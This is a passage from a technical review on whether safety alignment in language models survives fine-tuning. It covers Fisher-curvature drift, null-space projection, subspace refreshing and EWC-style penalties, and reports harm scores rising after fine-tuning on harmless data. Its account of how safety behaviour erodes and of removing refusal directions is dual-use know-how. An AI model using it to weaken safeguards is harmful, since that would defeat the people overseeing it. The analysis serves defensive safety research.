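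A failed attempt to merge language models also fits the idea that tasks share important directions. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) uses projection to combine eight fine-tuned models. With vision models, the projection kept 30.4 per cent of the length of the weight changes, and accuracy improved. With RoBERTa-large, an older language model, it kept 42.7 per cent, yet most tasks got worse and one score became negative. The researchers suggest that the removed directions may carry structure that every task needs, but they did not test this.

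Some researchers accept that safety is entangled in the ordinary weights and activations and look for better coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It proves that this method can recover a safety subspace to any desired precision, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error. But the proof assumes that a set of safety-relevant features exists, which is much of what Ponkshe et al. dispute. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) instead changes the coordinates of the weights to preserve safety during later fine-tuning.

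Activation steering also works without a permanent safety subspace. Adding or removing one direction can switch refusal on or off in a particular model. Ponkshe et al. regard this as local control, which may not survive further training.

### Drift towards sensitive directions

Even if safety has its own directions in weight space at the start, weight updates may turn towards them during fine-tuning. Springer, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect of fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data. They describe safety using the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities for safe answers change as its weights change. Near the aligned model, a weight change δ reduces safety by about ½δᵀFδ.

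Their theory applies when three conditions hold:

- A few directions account for nearly all of F, so safety is sensitive to those directions and insensitive to the rest.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later gradients towards them.

The third condition matters because the gradient changes as the model moves. Let g be the first gradient and H the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about −tg, which changes the gradient to g − tHg. Adding up the movement gives

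total change ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

The first part avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not.

Suppose a model has two weights, safety depends only on the first, and the first gradient is (0, 1). With the same H as before, Hg = (1, 2), so the first weight moves by ½t² even though its initial gradient is zero. If the first weight's entry in F is 1,000, the safety loss is ½ × 1,000 × (½t²)², or 125t⁴. This is 0.0125 at t = 0.1 and 0.2 at t = 0.2, a sixteenfold increase when the time doubles. Damage that grows this way would be hard to notice early on and then seem sudden.

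The published proof doesn't quite establish the law, because it allows an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The researchers first called the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions. A June 2026 abstract more cautiously gives sufficient conditions under which fixed first-order protection "can fail".

To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench requests, again from 1 to 5. The table shows results for four of the seven datasets.

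| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Llama, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 pieces of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on a hundred mathematics problems made it almost as harmful as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice did, but fine-tuning Llama on the same problems with LoRA had no effect. So harmless data can make a model much less safe, though how much depends on the model.

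The researchers then calculated δᵀFδ for each finished update, using a compressed version of F. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score was generally higher for the data that did more damage. But it missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because training on them breaks safety. Those instructions raised Llama's harm score to 3.70. With LoRA, which most subspace methods for language models use, the overlap score did not clearly track harm. Because calculating the score requires the finished weight change, it can flag a model before safety tests but not before training.

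These experiments are better evidence for the link between F and safety than for the drift. None measures how strongly the curvature turns the gradient, which would take too much computation, or checks whether the damage grows with the fourth power of time. The evidence for the first condition is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers estimated F from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, F could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, regardless of the model.

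### Projecting every step

The drift theorem describes ordinary training in which only the *first* gradient avoids the sensitive directions, so it doesn't directly apply to a method that projects every step away from a fixed subspace. If no step has a component along a protected direction, the sum of the steps has none either. In the two-weight example, deleting the first entry of every gradient keeps the first weight unchanged, however strongly the loss curves. Springer and colleagues nevertheless describe null-space projection as only temporary protection.

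The sensitive directions themselves can move, which is the part of their argument that still applies. Suppose safety depends on s = x + ½y², where x and y are two weights, and the safety loss is 500s². When both weights start at zero, only x has a first-order effect on s, so the method freezes x and trains y. When y reaches 0.1, s is 0.005 and the safety loss is 0.0125. When y reaches 0.2, the loss is 0.2. These are the same figures as in the drift example, although x never moved.

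Recomputing the protected direction solves the problem in this example. At y = 0.1 the sensitive direction is (1, 0.1), so a permitted step that raises y also lowers x slightly, which keeps s close to zero. This supports refreshing the directions, as OGPSA does, although refreshing improved only some of OGPSA's scores. NSPO's fixed directions stay valid for its sampled text but may become outdated for other prompts.

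Measurements on real models suggest that sensitivity changes during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tracked the Fisher matrix for safety through alignment and then through harmless fine-tuning. Alignment made it much smaller and flatter. Fine-tuning sharpened it again in the final projections of the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers. Refusals of harmful prompts dropped steeply, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. These measurements show that the curvature changes in size and location, but they don't directly show that the sensitive directions rotate. They also complicate the view that aligned models sit in a region of sharp curvature, because alignment reduced the curvature.

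*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that harmless fine-tuning gradually moves the weights towards directions associated with dangerous behaviour, as we would expect from drift. But there is also evidence that the loss on harmful content keeps much the same shape during fine-tuning, whatever the training method. If so, protected directions may stay valid for longer than the two-weight example suggests. Developers have to find out by experiment how often to refresh them.

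### When updates are already far apart

Forcing updates to be orthogonal may add little if they already barely overlap. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, compared plain LoRA with O-LoRA, which pushes each task's adapter to be orthogonal to earlier ones. Steele trained a vision model to classify images from ten groups of ten classes, one group at a time, and measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on earlier groups.

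| Training | LoRA rank | Forgetting (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 8 | 13.5 | 86.0 |
| O-LoRA | 8 | 12.9 | not given |
| EWC-LoRA | 8 | 9.0 | 90.3 |
| Plain LoRA | 4 | 8.6 | 90.2 |

Plain LoRA and O-LoRA did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.73, five runs each). Steele attributes this to the tasks' gradients already being far apart, about 60 degrees on average.

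However, the angle was about 60 degrees under both methods (1.06 radians for O-LoRA and 1.05 for plain LoRA). O-LoRA hardly changed the angle, so the result is little evidence of what truly perpendicular updates would achieve. By the squared-sine rule, when two gradients are 60 degrees apart, a quarter of each one's squared length still lies along the other.

Steele also fits a formula in which forgetting rises with the angle between tasks, from almost nothing when the tasks use the same directions to its maximum when they are perpendicular. Subspace methods assume the opposite. Steele attributes the result to the more different tasks also being harder to retain. If so, the formula reflects which tasks were chosen and gives no reason to make updates overlap. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also behave quite differently from two sets of image classes.

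### Weighting directions by curvature

EWC-LoRA, the third method in Steele's table, accounts for curvature in an older, simpler way. It uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's Fisher information on earlier tasks. EWC-LoRA reduced forgetting by a third, but so did halving the rank of plain LoRA.

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, extend the idea to whole directions by allowing any change δ for which ½δᵀFδ stays within a set limit, rather than forbidding some directions and leaving the rest free. The permitted changes form an ellipsoid, narrow in sensitive directions and wide in the others. If F has the values 100 and 1 along two axes and the limit is 0.5, the model can move by up to 0.1 along the first axis or up to 1 along the second. This suits an objective whose sensitivity fades gradually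 across directions, with no clear boundary between used and free ones. The method still depends on F staying about the same as the weights move.

A fixed subspace weighted by curvature has helped preserve safety behaviour in at least one setting. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85 per cent to zero. The researchers computed a safety subspace once, from the differences between the model's activations on harmful and benign text. They then added a Fisher-weighted penalty for disturbing it, and the refusal rate recovered to 75 per cent. The protection was therefore useful there without recomputing the subspace, although a guard model has a much narrower job than a general assistant.

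The main obstacle is computing the curvature. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix would have 64 billion billion entries. A common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal, which has one value per weight and which optimisers such as Adam already estimate during training. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) uses such estimates to bound the interference between combined models. It acknowledges that the diagonal may differ greatly from the true curvature, and that the size of the difference can't be determined from the optimiser's records.

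In the example at the start of the section, H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its diagonal approximation has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Under this approximation, the cross term between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 instead of 1, so it misses the same interaction that ordinary orthogonality misses.

Better curvature estimates may not be enough if a method works mainly by slowing training. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* finds that, under fixed training conditions, models fine-tuned on a narrow task lose general ability along a shared curve as they learn the task. Many stabilising methods only move a model along that curve more slowly. Such a method looks protective after a given number of steps, but the model would have lost as much general ability as under ordinary training by the time it had learned the task equally well. Detecting this requires comparing models that have made equal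 progress on the new objective.
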